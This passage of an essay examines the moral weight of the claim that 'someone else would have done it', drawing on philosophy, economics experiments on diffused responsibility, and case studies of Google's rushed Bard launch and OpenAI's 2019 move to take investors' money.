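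Courts also set their rules with consequences in mind. The justices in *Nix* declined to require stronger proof partly because they did not want to make it harder to convict guilty people. They counted only lawful ways of finding the body, to avoid rewarding police misconduct. A historian asking whether the police would have found the body would have to count an illegal search too. Courts assigned the burden of proof in these cases partly in response to an earlier wrong, either a broken promise to a suspect's lawyer or a penalty for protected speech. A developer that releases a model may have done nothing wrong, so Stevens's reason for making the wrongdoer bear the uncertainty may not apply to it.

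Courts can also demand evidence that historians rarely get. The Flick trial had 1,482 written exhibits and 51 witnesses besides the six defendants, who all testified, according to its official introduction in the Legal Tools database. Outsiders studying an AI developer usually must rely on what it chooses to publish, unless a lawsuit such as Elon Musk's against OpenAI makes internal records public. A company that keeps its launch plans private may be protecting trade secrets, so its silence is weaker evidence against it than a failure to produce the same plans in court. But its claim about what would have happened remains unproven until someone can examine those plans.

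## Whether a true claim justifies or excuses the act

Suppose launch plans disclosed in a lawsuit show that laboratory B would have released a comparable model in April if laboratory A had waited. This proves the replacement claim made by A's director. Critics can still ask why it should matter, since A released its model in March and nobody forced it to.

The director might be offering either of two defences, which the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished in a 1956 lecture. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for an act and argues that it was right or at least permissible. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but argues that they deserve less blame. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient has a justification, while a driver who hits a cyclist during a first, unforeseeable seizure has an excuse. The difference matters most for A's next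 decision. A may do the same again if the March release was justified, but if it was only excusable, A should have waited and ought to prepare so that it can wait next time.

A claim of compulsion can be offered as a justification or an excuse. A director who says that bankruptcy would have done more harm than the release is justifying the release, while a director who says that nobody could be expected to accept ruin is asking to be excused for it.

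The replacement claim makes a poor excuse. Excuses usually point to something that impaired the actor, such as ignorance, terror or a loss of control, and B's plans didn't impair A's director. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide Enron's losses before the company collapsed in 2001, seems to have recognised this. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the argument to defending a murder by saying that somebody else would have committed it. To help A, the replacement claim will usually have to work as a justification, by showing that the release did no harm.

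What A knew also matters, because blame generally depends on what people had reason to believe when they acted. If A expected to be alone in the market and heard about B's plans only in June, it was only luck that its release made little difference, and the director was willing to cause all of the harm. If A had excellent evidence that B would launch in April and B then unexpectedly cancelled, the release made a large difference, but the director deserves less blame for it.

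### The replacement argument

Laid out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If A had not released its model, B would have released one, with the same outcome.
2. So A's release made no difference to the outcome.
3. So A's release was not wrong.

The first premise is rarely exactly true. B would have released a month later, perhaps with different safeguards. If criminals use such a model to steal £2 million a month, A's release cost their victims about £2 million, even though B would soon have released its own. B's release may also have been uncertain. If there was a 95 percent chance that B would release, there was still a 5 percent chance that A's decision would make the whole difference. When the possible harm is catastrophic, that 5 percent chance may outweigh the benefits of any release.

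The step from "no difference" to "not wrong" assumes that an act can be wrong only because of the difference it makes. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may accept this. Most other people don't, since it would mean that an assassin did nothing wrong if a colleague was ready to fire in his place. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that most of us are unlikely to take the argument very seriously once we consider such cases. But he thought that anyone who believes moral decisions should depend mainly or wholly on their consequences would find the argument very hard to challenge.

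### George's job offer

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George objects to. The colleague replies that the research will continue whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

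A utilitarian, who wants people to produce as much well-being as possible, would tell George to accept the job, because his family would benefit and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right, and he objected even more to the idea that it was obviously right. Under utilitarianism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George may therefore have to spend his working life on weapons because another man would develop them more zealously, and his deepest convictions count only as one more item in the calculation. Williams thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

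The colleague is making two arguments. The family's poverty would support a compulsion claim even if there were no rival, and the rival's zeal would support a replacement claim even if George were rich. A director who cites investors and competitors together is combining the two arguments in the same way.

Williams's reply gives A's critics only limited support, because it defends George's right to refuse without establishing that accepting would be wrong. It does undermine the idea that a true replacement claim obliges anyone to act. B's readiness to release could not by itself have required A to go first.

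### Small differences and none

"Someone else would have done it" is easily confused with "my part was too small to matter". Glover separated arguments of this kind before assessing them. One common mistake is to compare what one person can do with the size of the whole problem. The teaching notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) list this mistake under "size illusions". Feeding one family looks negligible in a famine that affects millions, but that family still gets food.

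Glover's best-known example deals with effects too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can detect the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as they did the first week. Glover answered with a principle of divisibility, which holds that if it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm.

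This refutes the claim that a developer's contribution to some widespread harm is too small to count, but not the replacement claim. If another bandit is waiting to take my place, the villagers lose the same number of beans whether I join the raid or stay at home.

For a consequentialist, the remaining reasons to refuse are the side effects of refusing. In a passage that Pablo Stafforini quotes on his website, Glover suggests that acts of moral independence help create a climate with less social pressure. For example, A's refusal might make it easier for an engineer at B to object. Whether it would is a question of fact, and a refusal that nobody hears about can't have that effect.

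The argument itself also has side effects. According to Pomona College, Glover worried that people who learned it would use it to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. One response is to keep it "esoteric", known only to the few who would apply it correctly. A director who has just given the argument to a reporter can't keep it secret, since other developers will read the interview.

Some people will think it is a mistake to look for the act's effects at all. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a person who cares about fairness will think unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. Someone who runs a heater while the neighbours save power during a shortage takes an unfair advantage, even if the power stays on. By the same reasoning, a developer that abandons a restraint the others are observing, and profits from doing so, has treated them unfairly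 even if one of them was about to do the same.

### What people do together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit replied to the replacement argument while still judging acts by their consequences. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we judge each gunman only by the difference he made, neither harmed the victim, which is absurd. Parfit argues that they harmed him together, because he would have lived if neither had fired. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

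Without some limit, we could add any bystander to the set. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose laboratories A, B and C each have a finished model and would release it whatever the others did. All three are in the group, but a fourth laboratory with nothing to release is not. Each of the three can truthfully say that the other two would have released their models anyway, but together they are still responsible for the harm.

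In another of Parfit's cases, a second actor only responds to the first. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y then saves someone else's life in a way that also kills the poisoned man, immediately and painlessly, and does so only because the man is already dying. Parfit thought Y acted rightly. Y would not have killed the man if X had left him alone, so X by himself is the smallest group. The same reasoning applies to races. If B planned an April launch only because A was rushing to release in March, then A's restraint alone would have prevented both releases, and A can't use B's plan to claim that they share the responsibility.

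The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that a group can act wrongly even when no member does. If A knows that B and C will release anyway, holding back will save nobody, and it is hard to see what A should have done differently. I think the objection is right about that decision alone, but A usually has other decisions to make as well.

The developer can also ask B and C whether they would wait if it did. If it never asked, it has a weak basis for saying they would not.

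### Taking the post in order to do it better

A consequentialist might say that George has a duty to take the job because he would do less damage in it than his rival would. This defence is stronger than the plain replacement argument but incompatible with it, because a speaker who says "we do it more responsibly than they would" is claiming to make a difference and can't also say that the outcome would have been the same.

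Politicians have used this argument to defend arms sales. In October 2016 Boris Johnson, then a British minister, opposed a motion in the House of Commons to suspend sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. Falk and colleagues report that he told members other Western countries would quickly fill the space, with less compunction and less respect for humanitarian law. They add that such claims may often be excuses. One way to check is to ask whether the supplier refused any sales that its competitors would have made. If it refused none, its scruples did not change what it sold.

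George also keeps his rival out by taking the post, because there is only one. Most companies lack this advantage. A's release in March does not stop B from releasing in April, so the public may end up with both the careful model and the careless one. A director who says that the replacement would have been worse therefore has to show that A's release displaced B's, for instance by winning the customers B needed to fund its launch.

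George might change as well. After some years of good pay and friendly colleagues, he may work as hard as the rival would have. He could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make him resign and telling somebody who will hold him to it. Joseph Rotblat worked at Los Alamos because of the threat from Germany, and he left once Germany was no longer a threat.

### Pressure that the actor helped to create

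Suppose again that B moved its launch from July to April, this time because A's director boasted in January that A would beat everyone to market. By March it is true that B will release in April, but A caused B to move the date.

Moral philosophers often trace blame back to an earlier choice, much as courts do when a defendant created the emergency. The January boast and the March release therefore need separate judgements. Releasing in March may have been the best option left, but A is still responsible for the boast and for what followed from it. Similarly, someone who has promised the same evening to two friends may be right to visit the one who is ill, but still owes the other an apology.

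If A could have foreseen B's reaction, its fault also affects which alternatives count as acceptable in March, because we can reasonably expect more of the party that caused the trouble. Losing a tenth of its revenue might be too much to ask of a laboratory that unintentionally entered a race someone else had started, but not of the laboratory that started it.

### When people act on the excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they expect someone else to do the harm anyway. Falk and colleagues offered 124 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to have a healthy mouse gassed. Another 128 people received the same offer in groups of eight, where a single acceptance would kill all eight mice. Everyone in a group decided at the same time, and each person who accepted got €10 whatever the others did. A second experiment replaced each mouse with a €15 donation to a charity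 for children with cancer. In its groups, if even one person took the money, all eight donations, €120 in total, were cancelled. The table gives the share of people who took the money.

| Choice | Deciding alone | Deciding in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| €10 or a mouse's life | 46.0% | 58.6% |
| €10 or a donation, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% |
| €10 or a donation, second round | about 40% | 70.8% |

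The difference is modest for the mice (p = 0.04) and clearer for the donations (p = 0.004). The combined result was much worse than these percentages suggest. Every mouse in the groups died, and no group's donation was made.

Their excuse was nearly always true. In the first round of the charity experiment 41.7 percent of people in groups refused the money, so the chance that seven others would all refuse was about 0.2 percent. But the excuse was true partly because people acted on it. In Falk and colleagues' model, someone who cares only about consequences takes the money if

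*c* ≤ 1 ÷ *p*,

where *c* is how bad the harm seems to them, in multiples of the €10, and *p* is the chance that their refusal would prevent it. A person who thinks that chance is 25 percent will accept even if the death of the mice feels as bad as losing €40. Each acceptance lowers *p* for everybody else, which leads more people to accept. The researchers estimated that the average participant felt the death of eight mice as a loss of about €71. That figure depends on assumptions about how moral costs vary between people, but if it is roughly right, the groups did something that most of their members would have paid to prevent.

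People who thought their refusal was less likely to matter were more likely to take the money. Since they stated these beliefs after choosing, some may have been rationalising. To check, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people to predict the charity results, and these people gave similar estimates. A few participants refused the money on principle, including three of the 17 people in the charity experiment who were certain that their choice would change nothing.

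Another 240 people made the charity decision in turn, knowing what the people before them had chosen. In the first round, about 32 percent kept the €10 while the donation was intact, compared with about 95 percent once somebody before them had destroyed it. By then keeping the money hurt nobody, so the people in the second group need no excuse. People who went first were not significantly more likely to keep the money than people deciding alone (43.3 percent against 39.7 percent). But after seeing how the first round ended, 76.7 percent of them kept it in the second.

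Falk and colleagues could themselves truthfully claim that the mice would have died anyway. The mice were surplus to animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have gassed all of them, so the experiment saved some and caused no additional deaths. Participants learned this only afterwards, so it could not have been their reason for accepting.

Social norms may limit the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. Bartling and Özdemir ran a series of experiments on whether people act more selfishly when someone else could take the selfish option if they declined it. Their 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, reported that participants did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where there was no such norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another person could do so instead. The version published under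 the same title in 2023 makes a weaker claim, that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

A later experiment suggests that a norm against trading does not always stop people from trading. In 2024, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. When each person could make at most three trades, a trader who abstained could reduce the total, and 32 percent tried to make trades that earned almost nothing. When any trader could serve the whole market, abstaining achieved nothing, and 83 percent tried to make such trades, even though participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in both markets.

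Ziegler and colleagues also changed traders' beliefs directly. They showed some traders an earlier session in which many others had traded, and showed the rest one in which few had. Those who expected more competition traded more. This is better evidence that the belief itself affects behaviour than a correlation would be.

Hearing the excuse alone seems to have less effect. Holzmann (2026), in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, describes a survey experiment conducted with Alexander Danzer in which people chose between cheap products with high carbon emissions and cleaner, more expensive ones. For some participants, real money or a real emissions cut was at stake. People who read facts about the purchase along with a statement of the replacement excuse chose the polluting product more often than people who read nothing, but not significantly more often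 than people who read the facts alone. Holzmann calls the earlier findings on the excuse mixed. The effect was strongest in the experiments where participants really could be replaced, which is also where the excuse was closest to true. These results don't establish whether the excuse is a good one, and the stakes were only a few euros.

### Hinton's "normal excuse"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, gave a well-known version of the claim in May 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he had regrets about his life's work and told the New York Times he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He did not claim that this made the work right.

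Since then Hinton has mostly relied on a different defence. When he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, he distinguished guilty regret, over doing something one knew was wrong, from regret over something one would do again in the same circumstances but which may turn out badly. He said he had only the second kind, according to Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024). In an interview with Sun (2025), he explained that he had expected AI to be mainly good and had not been very aware of the risks.

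That is an excuse of ignorance, and it would work even if nobody else could have done the research. It is open to the objection that he should have looked into the risks sooner. He has said he wishes he had, as CKPG Today reported in *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). The excuse also doesn't cover work a researcher does after learning of the danger.

In December 2025, Hinton told Jany Hejuan Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that without him things might have been delayed "a week or two", so he didn't feel that guilty. This version of the replacement claim is more candid than his 2023 one because it admits that he made some difference. Like Christiano's guess of a few days, it is one person's estimate of his own importance, and both modesty and a wish for comfort would lower it. Other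 researchers independently worked out versions of backpropagation, the training method that Hinton helped to popularise in 1986, and this supports his estimate. But relatively few people kept working on neural networks while the field was out of fashion, so a week or two may well be too low.

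## Google's chatbot and OpenAI's turn to investors

Hinton could only guess how long the field would have waited without him. Two company decisions are easier to examine, because executives have testified about them under oath and some internal messages are public. Google released a chatbot in March 2023 after years of keeping similar systems to itself. OpenAI, founded as a non-profit in 2015, in 2019 created a company that could take investors' money. People close to each decision have said that competition forced it.

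### From LaMDA to Bard

By 2022 Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) but had not released it as a product. Outsiders knew of it mainly because an engineer, Blake Lemoine, had claimed it was sentient. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Rowe (2023), citing Bloomberg in *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*, reports that Google's senior managers declared a "code red" in December to speed up the company's AI work.

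The best evidence from before the launch is CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023), published in January. According to an internal memo, the LaMDA team had been "asked to prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". This work temporarily took priority over other projects, and some employees were to stop attending unrelated meetings. The team was testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had recently told employees that Google was moving more cautiously than a small start-up because wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for it. But he and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, hinted at a public product in 2023.

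| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's "code red" |
| 4 January 2023 | First reports that Microsoft will add ChatGPT features to its search engine, Bing |
| January 2023 | Google's LaMDA team is working on a response to ChatGPT |
| 2 February 2023 | Microsoft invites a journalist to a briefing on 7 February |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, for "trusted testers" only |
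| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft presents the new Bing |
| March 2023 | Google releases Bard to the public |

Google's employees could try Bard in February, and many warned that it was not ready. One thought its advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving could get people hurt. In March, according to Rowe, Google overruled an official risk assessment and released the chatbot. This account is second-hand, and nobody can judge how serious the objections were without seeing the assessment.

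### Ahead of Microsoft, or in answer to OpenAI?

Later in 2023 Elizabeth Reid, the vice president in charge of Google's search business, testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company and denied that it had rushed Bard out because Microsoft was about to announce its own product. She said that Microsoft's announcement had contained errors too, and that Google had been hesitant because the technology was new and made mistakes. *Alternative facts?*, published by the trade site Search Engine Land, treats her denial as an attempt to rewrite history. One of the site's writers had received Microsoft's invitation on 2 February, and Google announced Bard less than 24 hours before Microsoft's event, when Google had no product for the public to use.

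Reid was right that errors don't prove haste. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value after Bard gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in a public demonstration. But a careful company could have made the same mistake with such a new technology. Her reply doesn't explain Google's choice of date, however. If Google had ignored Microsoft and was equally likely to choose any of the 20 working days in February 2023, it had a 5 percent chance of picking the last one before Microsoft's event. If it wanted to speak first, the chance might have been 50 percent. An investigator who started at even odds would then be about 91 percent confident that Microsoft's event influenced the date.

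The 50 percent figure is a judgement, and the calculation would change if Google had another reason to choose that week. A draft announcement from January with the date already on it would help Reid, but it would not fully settle the matter, because reports of Microsoft's plans had been circulating since 4 January.

Google could also have moved up its announcement because of Microsoft and its chatbot because of OpenAI. The January memo, which Google issued before Microsoft sent its invitation, gives ChatGPT as the reason for the work. If Microsoft had cancelled its event, the LaMDA team would still have been under orders to respond to OpenAI. And Google didn't release Bard to the public until weeks after Microsoft's event. The memo therefore doesn't contradict Reid, who denied only that Microsoft was the cause.

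She was a Google witness, but it isn't clear which answer would have suited the company better. A firm accused of monopolising search benefits from showing that rivals push it to improve, but it looks bad if it held back a useful invention until a rival appeared.

### Would Google have launched without ChatGPT?

Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, was convinced that Google would have kept holding back its chatbot technology if OpenAI had not forced it to act. In an October 2023 interview for Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, he said that Google's leaders always had public relations in mind and remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing Nazi content overnight.

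Pichai gave a different account at a Salesforce conference in October 2025. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him saying that "in a different world" Google would have "probably launched our chatbot maybe a few months down the line". He said the chatbot still had many problems in 2022 and that people would not have accepted it from Google. He recalled that ChatGPT's launch excited him because he knew "the window had shifted". City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that he also mentioned Google's greater reputational risk, as Dean had soon after ChatGPT's launch.

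In a podcast in April 2026, Pichai put more weight on safety. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he said the internal system still gave answers that could be dangerous or inconsistent. It had not been through enough RLHF, the training method Christiano had worked on at OpenAI.

| Speaker | Why Google had waited | What Google would have done without ChatGPT |
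|---|---|---|
| Nemade, 2023 | Fear of bad publicity | Kept the technology to itself |
| Reid, 2023 | The technology was new and made mistakes | Not addressed |
| Pichai, 2025 | Flaws, and a greater risk to Google's reputation | Probably launched "a few months down the line" |
| Pichai, 2026 | Quality and safety, too little RLHF | No date given |

The reasons in the middle column largely agree, since a company that fears bad publicity will worry about the answers that would cause it. But Nemade's prediction conflicts with Pichai's 2025 prediction. They may disagree by only some months, if Nemade meant that Google would have waited another year, or they may disagree about whether Google would have launched at all.

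Pichai's estimate is hard to test because it is unclear when his "few months" begin. If they begin with ChatGPT's launch, they end around the spring of 2023, when Google released Bard. The code red would then have made no difference to the date, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction in the memo to put other projects aside. The memo is easier to reconcile with a start in March 2023, which would mean that ChatGPT brought Google's release forward by a few months.

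The estimate may also break the rule of cotenability, because it may rely on a public tolerance that would not have existed without ChatGPT. Pichai presumably meant by "the window had shifted" that people who had used ChatGPT would now tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes. Without ChatGPT, Google would have had to improve LaMDA enough to satisfy a less forgiving public, and to do so without OpenAI's example. Google might still have managed this in a few months.

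Pichai's 2026 account faces a hoop test. If Google was waiting for its chatbot to meet the company's standards, the chatbot should have met them by March 2023. Rowe's report of an overruled risk assessment suggests that it had not, at least in the view of the people who wrote the assessment. Pichai could reply that the system had improved a great deal since November, and CNBC reported that employees had noticed Apprentice Bard's answers getting better within weeks. Google may instead have lowered its standards once a rival was on the market, as one would expect if Nemade is right.

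Neither man is a neutral witness. Pichai was explaining, three years later, why his own company had lost its lead, and by then he knew that Google had caught up. Nemade spoke within a year of ChatGPT's launch, but a manager whose product never shipped may overestimate how timid his employer was. He also may not have known what executives were planning in late 2022.

A Google launch plan from before 30 November 2022 would be the most useful evidence for deciding between Pichai's estimate and Nemade's view. If Google had already set a target date in 2023, ordered servers for millions of users and assigned people to marketing, Pichai's estimate would be well supported. If the LaMDA team had proposed a release and executives had refused without saying what would change their minds, Nemade would probably be right. He has a little support from an earlier Google chatbot, Meena, which CNBC reports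 Google launched internally and later discontinued. Comparing the March risk assessment with any earlier review of LaMDA would also show whether Google judged both systems by the same standard.

Even if Nemade is right that OpenAI caused the release, Google was not forced in the sense used here. It had a large search business, and no public evidence suggests that a few more months of testing would have endangered the company. It could also have kept Bard limited to trusted testers, as it had for several weeks. Launching early also hurt Alphabet's share price. Pichai himself has described the situation more as a welcome opportunity than as a lack of choice.

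If OpenAI wanted to argue that the public would soon have had something like ChatGPT anyway, Pichai's 2025 remark would be its best evidence, and Nemade's view would be the best evidence against it. Pichai compared the episode to YouTube, which appeared while Google was working on video search, and to Instagram, which appeared while photos were already popular on Facebook. These cases show that large companies often have the ability and interest to make what a newcomer makes first, but not that they would have released it soon. In 2022, Google held back an able chatbot, and Anthropic kept its own, Claude, private.

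### "If it's going to happen anyway"

OpenAI's founders had started from a prediction about Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the correspondence, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit.

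Altman thought that AI was coming whoever built it, which is a replacement claim. But he also thought that AI would be better in some hands than in others, so he wasn't using the claim as an excuse or saying that OpenAI's work would make no difference. He said only that acting seemed good, not that he was forced to act.

The email's prediction has no time window, so it would still be true if AI arrived in 2100. It also leaves out the possibility that a well-funded competitor might speed Google up. An early sign of this came on 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced itself. Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was about to make large counter-offers to everyone joining OpenAI. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A fight over salaries doesn't show that DeepMind changed its research, but it shows that the two laboratories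 were reacting to each other from the start.

Musk's emails from early 2016 show how such a rivalry can distort an estimate. In February he wrote that DeepMind had a more than 10 percent chance of creating "a deep mind" within two or three years, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That rule may be sensible for someone already in a competition, but it is a poor way to decide whether one has to enter, because it makes every rival look dangerous, as the American estimates of Soviet missiles did.

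Google's later conduct supports part of Altman's prediction. By 2022 it had a chatbot that Kantrowitz describes as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better. AI of this kind would therefore probably have existed without OpenAI, although Google may have learned from OpenAI's published work. But Google had not released its chatbot to the public, and it hurried to do so only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman's argument was about who would build AI first, and it did not address how soon Google would release what it built.

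### How much money, and by when

OpenAI says it took investors' money because it could not compete with Google without it. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, its lawyers argued that it needed a commercial structure because advanced AI requires vast funding (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026). They also said that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026).

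Several witnesses supported this. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) describes testimony about August 2017, when an OpenAI system beat a top player of the video game Dota 2. Altman said Musk was impressed and immediately wanted to find far more capital. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the victory started the discussion about a for-profit company. "To make progress in AI, you need a big computer," he told the jury.

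Emails from the time confirm that the founders believed this. OpenAI (2024) published several of them while fighting the lawsuit. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote that the smallest computing cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger, because researchers had learned to run one experiment on hundreds of chips at once. In July, when OpenAI had 600 graphics chips, he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000.

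The founders' estimates of how much money they needed varied widely with how far ahead they looked. In the same July email, Sutskever said he wanted 5,000 chips as soon as possible, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. By November, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was writing in his private notes that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018. Sutskever expected AGI to eventually require up to $10 billion in hardware.

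The non-profit could have paid for the first of these. In another reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, about $135 million in all. That is less than Brockman's upper limit for 2018 alone and a tiny fraction of $10 billion. But his notes also include the remark that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". They appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published to show that Musk's lawyers had quoted them misleadingly. In November 2017, then, OpenAI expected to run short of money but had not yet done so. Like Colburn's drinker, it faced future ruin, but that alone didn't force it to change course that winter. It remained purely a non-profit for another sixteen months.

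### The alternatives the founders discussed

The messages from 2015 to 2019 mention at least nine ways of funding or organising OpenAI's work. One is a benefit corporation, or "b-corp", a company that can make profits for its owners but commits to a public purpose.

| Option | What happened |
|---|---|
| Remain a non-profit and raise more from donors | The founders tried this in the winter of 2017–18 |
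| Get cheap computing from a large company | In September 2016 Microsoft proposed $60 million of computing for $10 million |
| Merge with the chip start-up Cerebras | Brockman discussed the idea with Musk in July 2017 |
| Create a benefit corporation run by Musk | Musk registered one in September 2017, but the others refused to give him control |
| Merge into Tesla, Musk's car company | The other founders refused |
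| Sell a new cryptocurrency | Musk supported this in mid-January 2018 but had changed his mind by the end of the month, when the others had also lost interest |
| Become a government project | Brockman listed this as a later stage, without a date |
| Leave and start another organisation | Brockman ranked it third in November 2017 |
| Create a for-profit company inside the non-profit | OpenAI announced this in March 2019, with a cap on investors' profits |

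OpenAI's case has unusually good evidence on the checklist's question of whether alternatives were available, because people wrote the options down before there was a lawsuit, some of them in a private journal. In his notes of 6 November 2017, Brockman ranked a benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a non-profit "w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting third. He also recorded that the founders preferred the non-profit to Tesla. Sutskever mildly preferred a benefit corporation but could "be made happy in the non-profit world". This is strong evidence against a claim that OpenAI had no acceptable alternative in November 2017, although the second option depended on finding the money.

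The hardest question is whether donors would have provided the needed funding. Brockman's notes record Musk's opinion that fundraising was "super hard" and that donors would run away when they heard the $10 billion figure. Musk had failed to get Bill Gates interested enough to visit the office. But Musk had a reason to be discouraging, since he wanted OpenAI to become part of Tesla. He had also helped cause the shortage of money. In November 2015 he had urged the founders to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He then contributed less than $45 million and withheld funding during the 2017 negotiations, when another donor, Reid Hoffman, paid for salaries and operations.

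Imagining that Musk kept his promise requires only a small change to the known past. A billion dollars was more than six times Brockman's upper limit for 2018, so it might have supported the non-profit for several years, or fewer if costs grew as fast as Sutskever expected. Imagining that donors gave billions every year requires a much larger change. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told O'Brien that non-profit money can sometimes pay for very big projects, but that AI was then a risky investment. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at Microsoft had doubted OpenAI's claims. Donors with no prospect of a return would probably have been even harder to convince than a rich company that wanted to catch up with Google.

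Cheap computing from a partner was a more realistic way to gain time, and Microsoft's 2016 proposal shows that a company might offer it to a non-profit. In return, Microsoft wanted OpenAI's advice on what to offer its cloud customers. But a $50 million discount was much smaller than the "very capital-intensive projects" that Scott described Microsoft later building for OpenAI.

The need for money also doesn't explain why OpenAI chose the structure it did. Tesla or a company controlled by Musk might have provided capital. The founders rejected both options because they thought no one person should have absolute control over AGI. They may well have been right, but this was a judgement about who should run OpenAI. The claim that the 2019 structure was the only way to raise the money depends on that judgement as well as on the cost of computers.

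The founders' list also omits the option of giving up the attempt to match Google. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that OpenAI needed to "have the best AI results each year". A non-profit that studied the safety of other developers' systems, or worked on smaller ones, would have needed far less money. Ferguson's rule would exclude this alternative if nobody proposed it, but Schroeder's would not, and the founders had the means to carry it out. So the evidence supports the claim that OpenAI would need investors if it was going to compete with Google at the frontier. To show that OpenAI was forced to turn to investors, one must also show that letting Google lead would have been unacceptable. Musk believed it would, and wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", but testimony about the price of computers does not confirm that belief.

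In July 2017 the founders briefly added a reason that seems to have carried little weight. Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, which was "maybe another reason to change course". He seems to have favoured a change already, since he called this "another" reason. A threat of theft is also an odd reason to prefer a for-profit company to a non-profit.

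The same-actor claim is stronger than the claim of compulsion. If OpenAI had not created its for-profit company in March 2019 but had kept trying to build the most capable systems, its costs would have kept rising, and within a few years it would probably have had to seek investors or merge with a richer company. Musk agreed at the time. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI, he wrote to the others that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." This agreement is good evidence because the two sides later opposed each other in a bitter lawsuit. But Musk was already a rival when he wrote the email, as he had said he would build AGI at Tesla.

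### What the founders wanted

The judges in the Krupp case asked whether pressure had overpowered the defendants' will or merely coincided with it. Musk's lawyers raised a similar question about OpenAI, though without comparing it to Krupp, when they quoted Brockman's note that "we truly want the b-corp". If the founders wanted a for-profit company anyway, the cost of competing with Google may not have been their reason for creating one.

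OpenAI replies that the founders preferred a benefit corporation but were open to remaining a non-profit if it could raise enough. The longer extracts support this, showing the founders worrying about money and then agreeing to try fundraising first. They also show other motives. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", meaning Musk, and that converting to a benefit corporation without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". These notes are valuable because he wrote them for himself. They show several motives for the same change, so it is hard to know whether the need for capital would have been enough alone, or whether the change would have happened without it.

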